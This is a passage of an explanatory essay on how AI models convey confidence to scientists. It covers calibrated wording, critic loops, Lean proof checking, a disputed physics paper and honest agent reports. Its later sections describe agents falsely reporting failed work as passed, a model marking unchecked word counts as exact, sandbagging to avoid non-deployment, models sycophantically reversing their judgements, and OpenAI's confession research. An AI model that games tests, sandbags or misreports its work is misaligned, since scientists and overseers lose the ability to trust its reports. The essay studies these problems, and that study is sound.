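As with the scores for the Erdős solutions, both sets of labels could be perfectly calibrated. The uniform label is useful to a newcomer because it shows that the model is often wrong. But she only needs to learn that once, and it's easy to start skipping a phrase that appears before every claim.

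### How readers respond

Experiments suggest that people respond to this kind of wording, but also to features of an answer that have little to do with whether it is right. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when given the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

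The researchers also varied how much uncertainty the explanations expressed. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chemist needs the second improvement, which requires wording that varies from answer to answer.

The choice of phrase also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. This seemed to be because they relied less on its wrong answers, though they still followed some of them. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

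"Here's something to consider" is closer to the impersonal kind, since it doesn't describe the model as unsure. But neither experiment tested scientists on open problems in their own fields. A specialist can judge a proof by its content, and its tone probably matters less to them than the tone of medical advice does to a layperson.

### Ways to train the wording

A developer can change a model's wording with human preference data, with rewards for accurate statements of confidence, or with written rules about behaviour.

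People compare or rate a model's replies, and training on this preference data makes the kinds of replies they rate higher more common. If people prefer answers that sound sure, the model will learn to sound sure. The same process can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

OpenAI uses feedback from users, and its use of that feedback has gone wrong before. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become sycophantic. In an explanation quoted in *Openai chatgpt gpt 4o update sycophantic*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It planned to change its training methods and its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

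Feedback also shaped OpenAI's models after Weil's interview. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update, GPT-5.3 Instant, which reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". Reducing both could make the remaining hedges more informative, but OpenAI said it made the change because both the caveats and the phrasing interrupted the flow of conversation. The update was for ChatGPT's fast model, and its description does not mention scientists. A February update had made the previous fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, "more measured and grounded in tone", also as a matter of style.

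Rewards for stated confidence would address accuracy more directly. The model gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right, and the developer scores the probability. A standard penalty is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the true chance of being right is p and the model states q, the average penalty is:

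p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The model's average penalty is lowest when its stated confidence, q, equals its actual chance of being right, p. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.57 if the model states 90% and 0.21 if it states 30%.

The Brier score also rewards separating likely claims from unlikely ones. If the model gives all ten of the chemist's claims 50%, its average penalty is 0.25. If it gives the likely group 80% and the unlikely group 20%, the penalty falls to 0.16. By contrast, the threshold rule from OpenAI's hallucination paper only affects whether the model answers, so it doesn't directly affect how the model words a guess.

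There is some evidence that models can learn to state their confidence. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3, a much older OpenAI model, to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They used examples rather than a reward, and based each target confidence on how often GPT-3 got that type of question right. Hilton was at OpenAI at the time, so the company has long known of the idea, but it has not said that it trains GPT-5 or its successors this way. Training with either examples or a reward also requires questions with known answers, and a model that learns to judge its arithmetic may not judge its new proofs equally well.

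### What the Model Spec asks for

OpenAI definitely uses written rules. It says that it trains its models to follow the Model Spec, and the October 2025 edition lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce harm from a model's mistakes. In that edition, OpenAI also warned that its released models did not yet fully reflect the document. A December update had replaced the October edition by the time Weil gave his interview.

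The Spec gives each rule a level of authority, which determines who can override it and how. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Don't be sycophantic" as a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" as a guideline in the February 2025 edition. Under the definitions in the October edition, a user has to be explicit to override a user-level rule, but context alone can override a guideline. If "Express uncertainty" was still a guideline in that edition, a physicist who asked for just the number might get it without a caveat, and the model would still be following the Spec.

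The rule on sycophancy covers more than flattery. The February edition, quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), says that the assistant "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything" and may politely push back when a request conflicts with established principles or the user's own interests. Researchers need this pushback when their question rests on a mistake.

The August 2026 update deals with that case more directly. OpenAI said it clarifies how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes fit Weil's aim. If a biologist asks why a protein binds to a certain receptor when it doesn't, a plain correction is better than a humble-sounding list of possible reasons. In its short notice, OpenAI does not explain how the new section differs from the older guidance on uncertainty, and does not mention research.

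The first edition of the Spec, from May 2024, was more specific about what OpenAI wanted. It ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a confident wrong answer. This order makes sense for a question about medicine doses, but it puts no answer above a hedged wrong one, which is often useful in the conversation between colleagues that Weil described. The ranking also explains why OpenAI might not want a model to hedge everything, since a hedged right answer ranks below a confident one.

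*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well models follow its Model Spec, which includes default behaviour on honesty and factuality. A good score would show that a model hedges when it should under the Spec, but not whether its hedges match its errors in research. Testing that requires research problems with known answers.

### The Physics Letters B paper

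A dispute over a physics paper gives some idea of how much difference better wording might have made. Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, asked several models about a paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics that he had co-written in 2014. Hsu writes in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that GPT-5 summarised it perfectly and then proposed a new line of research. This became his *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), published in Physics Letters B. He thinks it is the first theoretical physics article whose main idea came from an AI.

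In a nonlinear quantum theory, the law that governs how a system changes depends on the system's state, unlike in ordinary quantum mechanics. Hsu wanted to know whether such theories can be compatible with relativity, which has no preferred way of dividing spacetime into successive moments.

GPT-5 suggested using equations by the physicists Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger, in which a slice can move forward in time at one place before another. If two places are too far apart for light to travel between them, the order in which the slice moves forward there should make no difference. Hsu's paper expresses this requirement as a mathematical condition and applies it to three nonlinear theories.

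Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, objected that the condition tests for the wrong property. A theory is local, in the sense that matters here, if the law at each point depends only on conditions at that point. Oppenheim, in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), applied the condition to linear and nonlinear theories of both kinds:

| | Linear theory | Nonlinear theory |
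|---|---|---|
| Local | Passes | Passes |
| Nonlocal | Fails | Fails |

GPT-5 had proposed a test for nonlocal theories, but Hsu needed one for nonlinear theories. Whether a theory passes GPT-5's test depends on whether it is local, and linearity makes no difference.

The most damaging case is the local nonlinear theory that Steven Weinberg proposed in the 1980s. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski showed about 35 years ago that it allows signals to travel faster than light. In Oppenheim's example, Alice and Bob hold two particles whose spins are entangled, so measuring one fixes the other. The law for Bob's particle has an extra term proportional to its average spin, which starts at zero. If Alice finds her particle pointing up, Bob's now points down, its average spin becomes −1, and the extra term instantly becomes nonzero, however far away he is. Hsu's condition doesn't detect this because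 it doesn't account for entanglement combined with measurement.

Hsu replied in the comments on Oppenheim's blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). He pointed to a newer nonlinear theory by the physicists Kaplan and Rajendran. As Hsu understands it, they believe their theory escapes the Gisin–Polchinski argument. The theory fails the new condition, so he suggested that the condition might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. He also argued that physicists are still proposing theories of this kind, and that the question deserves a closer look using quantum field theory.

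The reply reasonably defends the condition's usefulness, but it doesn't answer the main objection. The Kaplan–Rajendran theory is nonlocal in Oppenheim's sense, and a nonlocal linear theory would also fail the condition. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri agreed that the condition detects nonlocality, but thought it could still help rule out theories like Kaplan and Rajendran's, where the nonlocality is hidden in the way the law depends on the state.

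Kajuri also raised a problem that neither GPT-5 nor Hsu had mentioned. In 1999 Torre and Varadarajan showed that the Tomonaga–Schwinger approach generally fails when quantum fields evolve between arbitrary slices in more than two dimensions. Hsu answered that their result concerns evolution between distant slices, while his condition concerns tiny changes to a single slice.

Later papers have mostly disagreed with Hsu. Diósi, in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026), called Hsu's central claim incorrect and gave a proof that local nonlinear theories satisfy the condition. He and Oppenheim draw different conclusions from this. Diósi thinks such theories remain compatible with any choice of slices even though they violate causality, while Oppenheim regards the instant influence on Bob's particle as a violation of relativity. *A relativistic gravitisation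 of quantum theory?* (November 2026) described the claim that nonlinear theories typically violate the condition as rebutted, and gave locality as the correct criterion.

### Would softer wording have exposed the error?

A general warning about mistakes would probably have changed little, because Hsu already knew AI could make them. The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* (2025) reported that he compared working with AI to working with a "brilliant but unreliable genius" whose mistakes even experts can miss. He checked the work with several other models, and the journal sent the paper to reviewers. If GPT-5 had introduced its proposal as something to consider, Hsu would have responded the same way, by considering it.

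More careful wording at one step might have helped. Weinberg's theory satisfies the condition as long as microcausality holds, meaning that measurements too far apart for light to connect them don't interfere with each other. Hsu argues that under nonlinear evolution, microcausality "need not hold at later times". But elsewhere in the paper Hsu treats microcausality as actually failing, and states in the abstract that nonlinear theories violate the condition. Kajuri noticed that the argument supports only the weaker statement, and wrote that the claim needed more caution.

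If the paper had kept to "need not hold", readers would have seen that it did not rule out Weinberg's theory. They might then have noticed that both of the theories it did rule out were nonlocal, which is close to Oppenheim's objection. It is unclear whether GPT-5 or Hsu wrote the stronger wording, but Hsu takes full responsibility for the paper.

But the deeper mistake was about what the condition tests, and a confidence level for the derivation would not have revealed it. Oppenheim said in his blog post that he had no reason to doubt the mathematics. A well-calibrated model might have been 95% confident that it had derived the condition correctly, and a reader could easily have taken that as confidence in the whole idea. To warn the reader, the model would have had to give a separate, much lower confidence that the condition could pick out nonlinear theories. It would have needed a reason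 for that doubt, such as trying the condition on a linear nonlocal theory and seeing it fail.

### Agreeing with the critic

Sycophancy makes it harder to use a second model to find such mistakes. Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review Hsu's paper, and none found the flaw until he prompted them explicitly. GPT-5.1 then responded that his challenge was "exactly the right one".

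In an earlier trial, Gemini had praised the paper as a breakthrough, then reversed its assessment as soon as he mentioned the previous work. GPT-5.1 did better, pointing out without help that the paper contributed nothing new. Oppenheim saw a similar pattern with a paper on gravity and entanglement in *Nature*. He told a model that the paper contained at least two significant mistakes. The model could not find them, but it agreed that the paper was fatally flawed after reading his critique.

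These are a few conversations rather than a measurement. They don't prove that the models were sycophantic, because a model that had missed a flaw should change its mind when someone explains it. Researchers could test for sycophancy by giving the same model a sound objection and a plausible but false one. If it accepts both, a scientist can't use its agreement to judge whether an objection is sound.

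Training a model to sound less sure, for example by presenting its results as suggestions, could also make it more likely to drop a correct result when a professor disagrees.

### When doubt is the mistake

By the autumn of 2026, a tentative tone would have been clearly wrong for some kinds of research problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists in areas of theoretical physics ranging from fluid flow to black holes. Without AI, a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably longer. Every problem has a definite answer, usually a number, that is hard to guess.

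GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's Codex software with web access and the ability to run code, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of about $2.30. The one it missed required an equation that would produce a given curve, and none of the other four models solved it either.

If Astra had said it was 60% confident in each answer, its confidence would have been 38 percentage points too low, because it got 49 out of 50 right. That would have been a serious calibration error despite the modest tone. The researchers ran each model only once, and a score of 49 out of 50 is statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%, but even 89% is far above 60%.

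Too much doubt also wastes time. A physicist who took such a caveat seriously and redid every calculation by hand might spend 50 working days to find one error, and might make a few new ones. When Chandra and colleagues first graded the answers, they thought Astra had got several more wrong, but the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected them, Astra's answers matched. If Astra had deferred to the experts, it would have replaced right answers with wrong ones.

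More humility would still have helped in some cases. Without web access, Astra's score fell to 46, and it rejected two of the problems it missed as impossible. GPT Pro had made the same mistake in its first reply to Lupsasca. In both cases, "I could not find a solution" would have been accurate.

How confident an answer should sound also depends on the model. With web access, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model whose weights are public, solved 27 of the problems. A label that readers take to mean "about even odds" would suit its answers quite well but make Astra's seem much less reliable than they are.

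Astra's score doesn't justify the same confidence in every part of research. The specialists had already chosen the problems and checked that each had an answer. Chandra and colleagues point out that in real work, a concrete calculation comes late in the process. In their experience, which they did not back with measurements, current agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard, and the new problems they propose tend to focus on dull details.

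GPT-5's mistake in Hsu's paper was its choice of what to calculate. A model as good at calculation as Astra could still make the same mistake, so the best reply to a question like Hsu's might present the algebra confidently but express doubt about whether the condition tests the right thing.

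## Using the model to check its own answers

In the January interview, Weil suggested using the model as its own critic to catch more of the mistakes it initially misses, which careful wording can't warn a scientist about. In this set-up, called a critic loop, one call to the model writes an answer and a second looks for faults in it. The first then revises the answer, and the user sees only what passes.

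The loop can help even if both calls go to the same model, because finding a fault is often easier than avoiding one. For example, working out which two numbers multiply to 8,633 takes much longer than checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633.

### What OpenAI has released

OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes GPT-5 Pro as the ordinary reasoning model in a setting that "makes use of parallel test time compute", meaning that it runs several computations at the same time after the user asks a question. OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Pro the same way in April 2026.

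OpenAI has not disclosed how pro mode turns parallel work into one answer. A common guess is that the system generates several lines of reasoning and selects the best. It could use a critic to choose, or it could take the most common answer, which involves no criticism. Picking the best attempt also differs from Weil's loop because it always returns one of the attempts, even if all of them are bad. Whatever process GPT Pro used when Lupsasca first asked about his black hole equation, it didn't stop the model from telling him that there were no symmetries.

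OpenAI's newer multi-agent features mostly divide work among agents. In the developer guide for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes one instance of the model coordinating several others and combining their results. It recommends this for tasks that split cleanly into independent parts. *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) reports that an October update gave GPT-6 Pro multiple agents that can work on different parts of a task. If one agent searches the literature while another does a calculation, they are not checking each other's work.

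The release notes describe one checking tool, Code Review in Codex, but it checks proposed code changes and shows the user its findings instead of hiding whatever fails. None of this confirms that OpenAI gave scientists the loop Weil outlined, though the company may use one without saying so.

### How much a critic can help

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 30 are right. A critic passes 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so the user sees 27 right answers and 21 wrong ones. About 56% of the answers that pass are right, up from 30%.

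The critic is three times as likely to pass a right answer as a wrong one, so its approval triples the odds that an answer is right, from 30:70 to 90:70. If a second critic is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, its approval triples the odds again, to 270:70, or a probability of about 79%.

If the second critic makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it accepts the same 48 answers, and 56% of them are right, as before. Two calls to one model probably share some mistakes but not all. If the second critic accepts 60% of the wrong answers that the first accepted, instead of 30%, about 66% of the final answers are right.

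The result also depends on how good the original answers were. Of the 200 Erdős solutions in Weil's lecture, perhaps 30 were correct. One such critic would leave 78 solutions, of which 27, or 35%, would be correct. The mathematicians would have much less to read, but most of it would still be wrong.

These assumed pass rates are realistic for GPT-5 on simple facts. Kalai and his co-authors tested a safeguard in which GPT-5 answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This kept about 86% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. GPT-5 had made the same mistake twice in the wrong answers that remained, and it would probably repeat many of those mistakes on a third attempt.

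Revising answers can undo the gain from checking them. Suppose the model always solves 30 of 100 problems and never solves the other 70. If it keeps revising until the critic accepts its answer, each wrong answer has an independent 30% chance of passing. Within ten attempts, a wrong answer will have passed for 97% of the unsolvable problems (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The user then sees about 30 right answers and 68 wrong ones, so 31% are right, almost the same as with no critic. Real revisions might do better because they respond to specific objections, but they might instead hide the fault more effectively. A system can avoid this by limiting the number of attempts and reporting that it found no acceptable answer when they run out.

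### Experiments on self-checking

For *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on these questions, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. They had models judge their own answers, those of other models in the same family and those of models from other families. They measured the verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. For the first critic above, it would be 56 − 30 = 26 percentage points.

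Models gained least from checking their own answers and most when a model from another family checked them. The researchers also found that a checker accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions resembled the ones it was judging. Reasoning training made the Qwen3 models much better at solving problems but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

The gains may be small partly because reasoning models already check their work, leaving fewer errors for a separate check to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older model families. OpenAI's reasoning models may also check their work this way, though the experiment used openly available models much weaker than GPT-5's successors.

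*Verification Mirage* (2026) ran a stricter test, using questions about medical images and only answers already known to be wrong. Six models each judged the wrong answers of all six, in a fresh conversation and without being told which model had written them. Even after the analysis accounted for some models being more lenient and some errors being easier to miss, models were consistently more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. Starting a new conversation and hiding the author, as a critic loop might do, therefore didn't make the checker independent.

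*QED* (2026) reports the same problem in a system for proving theorems. In early versions, one model wrote proofs and then checked them in separate calls. It often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, so the developers moved to a more independent checking stage. They observed this while building the system, not in a controlled comparison.

Checking also gets harder as the model that writes the answers improves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 checkers with 15 models that wrote answers. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to catch, while stronger models did this less. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern when GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step. All three spotted errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at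 spotting its own errors.

This limits how much a loop can improve a strong model's answers. If 80% of the model's answers are right, and its critic passes 90% of the right answers and 60% of the subtler errors, then 86% of the answers that pass are right. That is a gain of 6 points, compared with 26 for the weaker model in the first example.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" setting, as a checker of advanced proofs. It accepted 112 invalid proofs. It also rejected 95 valid ones, nearly always because it was too strict. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. Most of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted contained faulty reasoning or an incomplete argument, although it made relatively few errors of those kinds in its own proofs.

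In Weil's loop, the user would never see the 95 rejected proofs, and the critic could discard a correct solution to an open problem because of how it was written.

Training may reduce some of these weaknesses. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models became much more accurate at judging their own solutions after training on that task. They also got better at judging another model's solutions and needed less text to solve a problem. OpenAI could train its models this way, but the training requires a way to determine whether the model's verdict was right, and research problems don't provide one.

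### Proof checking as an independent critic

In mathematics, Lean can check a proof without using a language model. A person or a model first has to write the theorem and its proof in Lean. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that a small program called the kernel then checks the proof. People have to trust the kernel, but not whoever wrote the proof.

The kernel rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow from the definitions, the axioms and what came before, however plausible that step looks to a model. In the arithmetic above, this puts the share of wrong proofs that pass close to zero, so almost everything that passes is right even if the model is usually wrong.

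Models can now write such proofs. In *Lean*, Leo de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, gives the example of Alexeev and Mixon, who resolved an Erdős problem with a $1,000 prize and had ChatGPT write the Lean proof. If a model could write Lean proofs for 20 of the 30 correct solutions in Weil's lecture, mathematicians could identify those 20 without reading the other 180. The remaining ten correct solutions would go unidentified, because failing to produce a Lean proof doesn't show that a theorem is false.

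Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't guarantee that the formal statement means what the paper says. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, explains the difference with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement resembles the theorem but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, whereas ℕ in Lean includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as properly written and would reject only an attempt to prove it.

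Someone would notice that mistake as soon as they tried to write the proof. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. If a theorem accidentally applies only to numbers that are both greater than 3 and less than 2, it is true because there are no such numbers, and Lean will accept a proof of it that has no bearing on the intended problem.

An expert can check a two-line statement quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Many definitions are in Mathlib, a library that human experts have checked carefully. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, the mathematician Mitchell Taylor (2026) says the library is his main reason for using Lean on his own papers. But Mathlib doesn't cover everything yet. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 more lines.

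Buzzard's hardest case is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it that uses an AI-written library, with the crucial definitions in about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that the system managed to prove it. This makes sense because a mistake in one definition would probably leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false.

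Among the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 results came with Lean code, and Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

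The same gap can exist between a main result and the claims around it. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on exotic spheres, spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. One example is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the proof of one such counterexample. The papers also claim that infinitely many exotic spheres exist, which that proof does not establish.

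Someone also has to run the checker. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't vouch for anything until he saw the code compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel itself can contain mistakes. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept an invalid proof, and a model trained to get proofs accepted might find and exploit another. De Moura points out that users can export a proof and check it with a separate program. A program written independently is unlikely to have the same bug, so it works like the second independent critic in the arithmetic above.

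Writing a claim formally can also expose an overstatement before anyone checks the proof. Hsu writes in his abstract that nonlinear quantum theories violate his condition, but Diósi proved that local ones satisfy it. Nobody could have written a valid Lean proof of the general claim. To attempt one, Hsu or GPT-5 would have had to specify which theories they meant, although physicists would first have needed formal definitions for that part of quantum field theory.

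### Why laboratory science has no equivalent

A theorem follows from definitions that people have chosen, so a computer can be given everything it needs to check the proof. Whether a drug binds to a protein depends on the physical properties of both molecules. A computer can check a biologist's statistics or algebra, but someone has to do an experiment to find out whether the mechanism is real.

In one of OpenAI's case studies from November 2025, scientists led by the immunologist Derya Unutmaz had spent months trying to explain a change in human immune cells. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 proposed a probable cause within minutes of being given their unpublished chart, but it took a laboratory experiment, which the model also suggested, to confirm the idea.

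An experiment can be an excellent check on a language model's hypotheses because the way cells behave doesn't depend on the model's mistakes. Suppose 30 of 100 hypotheses are true, and an experiment detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. Testing all 100 would confirm, on average, 24 true hypotheses and 3.5 false ones, so about 87% of the confirmed hypotheses would be true. But each test may take weeks, so the results won't be available before the model replies. A positive result also supports only the prediction that the scientists tested, and a different mechanism might produce the same result.

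A second model can still check an explanation against what it learned in training. Lu and colleagues found that this kind of checking helped less on GPQA and other tests of specialised science than on mathematics and logic puzzles, because judging a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. If GPT-5 has learned something false about a receptor, a second copy will probably have learned it too.

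Ordinary software can check some parts of a scientific argument. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a method that picks out mathematical identities while a model is still reasoning and tests them by direct calculation, without another call to a model. This takes less work than writing a full formal proof and could help wherever research involves equations. It can catch an algebra mistake in a model of how a disease spreads, but not an error in the assumed infection rate.

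### Whether filtering makes a model humbler

Filtering brings a model's confidence closer to its accuracy even if its wording never changes. If a model presents every answer as certain but only 30% are right, its confidence is 70 percentage points too high. One critic from the earlier example reduces the gap to 44 points, and two independent critics reduce it to 21. If the system also reports that it has no answer when nothing passes, it is abstaining too.

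Answers that pass may still sound more certain than they should. The user can't tell a solution that passed on the first attempt from one that passed on the tenth, which may have passed only by luck. The critic might have flagged a lemma and then accepted a weak reply, and a mathematician would want to know which lemma.

Showing the verdicts would tell the user much more. With two independent critics and 1,000 answers, of which 300 are right, the results would be:

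| Verdict | Answers | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both critics accept | 306 | 243 | 79% |
| One accepts | 348 | 54 | 16% |
| Neither accepts | 346 | 3 | 1% |

A system that shows only the first group, with no explanation, discards 57 right answers and gives the user no reason to doubt the 63 wrong ones it shows. If it also showed the second group and the verdict on each answer, a scientist could start with the first group and treat the second as ideas for discussion, which "Here's something to consider" would describe accurately.

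Since OpenAI's October update, GPT-6 Pro users can open completed tasks to see what each agent did. If OpenAI assigned one of those agents to criticise the answer, scientists could read its objections there, even when the answer passed.

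## Whether the model reports its own work truthfully

A scientist can also compare GPT-6 Pro's record of what each agent did with the model's own account of the work. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching the literature, writing code, running it and fixing what fails. The agent usually finishes by writing a report, and a scientist who has handed over a day's work may read nothing else.

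A model can be well calibrated about facts and still write a misleading report. Suppose a biologist asks an agent whether a gene's activity predicts how long patients survive. The agent analyses the data in 20 ways, and one analysis gives a result that would come up by chance only 5% of the time. If the agent reports only that analysis, every number in the report may be correct. But even if the gene's activity doesn't predict survival, 20 independent analyses have a 64% chance of producing at least one such result (1 − 0.95²⁰), so the biologist can't judge the finding without knowing about the other 19.

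The report therefore has to include which steps the agent ran, which ones failed or were never run, and how strong the result is given all that. Better knowledge of the world won't fix a false report of this kind. Unlike a model guessing a stranger's birthday, which lacks the information, a model that reports a failed test as passed usually has the error message in its context.

### How training can teach false reports

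The grader in reinforcement learning may be a set of automatic tests or another model that reads the result, and either can accept unfinished work that looks finished.

Suppose an agent has to run ten simulations and two of them crash. The grader gives 0.6 points for reporting the crashes and 1 point for claiming that all ten worked, unless it catches the false report, in which case it gives 0. If the grader catches a share c of false reports, a false report earns 1 − c points on average. When c is below 40%, that is more than the 0.6 points for an honest report, so training will teach the model to lie.

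If the developer raised the score for the honest report to 0.9, the grader would need to catch only one false report in ten, but the model would gain less from getting the last two simulations working. As long as one score rewards both good work and honesty about bad work, strengthening one incentive weakens the other.

### Confessions

OpenAI has tried scoring them separately. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), published less than two months before Weil's interview, describes a method in which the model gives its normal answer and then, when prompted by a system message, produces a second output called a confession.

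In the confession, the model lists the instructions and goals that its answer should have met, including unstated ones, and assesses whether the answer met each one. It also lists any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so admitting that it cheated does not lower the model's reward.

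The obvious objection is that a model able to fool the judge of its answers could also fool the judge of its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, reply that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the second reward. In their example, a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50% chance. A false confession might also have a 50% chance of success. But an honest one is easy to write and easy to check, because the model can point to the code that does the cheating. If the judge accepts honest confessions 90% of the time, to pick a figure, the average rewards are:

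| What the model does | Reward for the answer | Reward for the confession |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt and reports it honestly | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Cheats and denies it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheats and admits it | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A model that cheats earns more reward if it admits to cheating, even though the judge is easy to fool. But cheating still earns more reward than an honest attempt, so this training would produce a model that cheats and then admits it. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

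OpenAI tried the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family. It then tested the model on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke cheating, hallucination and failures to follow instructions. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Under OpenAI's definition, this appears to be a share of all answers, including the good ones, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed would be higher. For example, if the model misbehaved in half of its answers, it failed to confess in about 9% of those cases.

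In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write sentences of set lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. One user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its hidden reasoning, the model wrote that its counts might not be exact, but it still put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as though it had counted. In its confession, it wrote that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words. During training, the answers scored better with the weak judge and worse with a stronger one, but the confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

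Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer training run. Training made clear admissions of failure much more common when the model had misbehaved, but it made little difference when the model had behaved well, because false confessions were already rare.

One test seemed to show the opposite. The model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which can lead a model to give wrong answers on purpose (known as sandbagging). In most of the apparent failures, the trained model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to avoid scoring above 50%. A scientist would want to know the reason, because whether a model couldn't solve a problem or chose not to affects whether it is worth trying again.

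Almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed, which limits how useful the method could be for research. While working on Hsu's paper, GPT-5 proposed a test for the wrong property. It could hardly have confessed to this, because there is no sign that it had detected the mistake, though it could have confessed to skipping a check if it had done so. Confessions also have a fixed structure, and Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer everything on the form honestly and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about.

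Even so, a list of uncertainties and judgement calls with each answer would serve Weil's aim by showing specific places where the work might be wrong.

OpenAI called the method a proof of concept, tested with relatively little computation and data. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues still hoped to try it on a larger scale. They thought it could be used in all of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, because the judge does not need to know the right answer. OpenAI does not mention confessions in the system card for GPT-5.5, released that April, and it is unknown whether any released model has had this training.

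### Tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

To measure false reports, a tester needs tasks where the truth about the work is already known. An impossible task is the simplest case, since any claim to have completed it is false.

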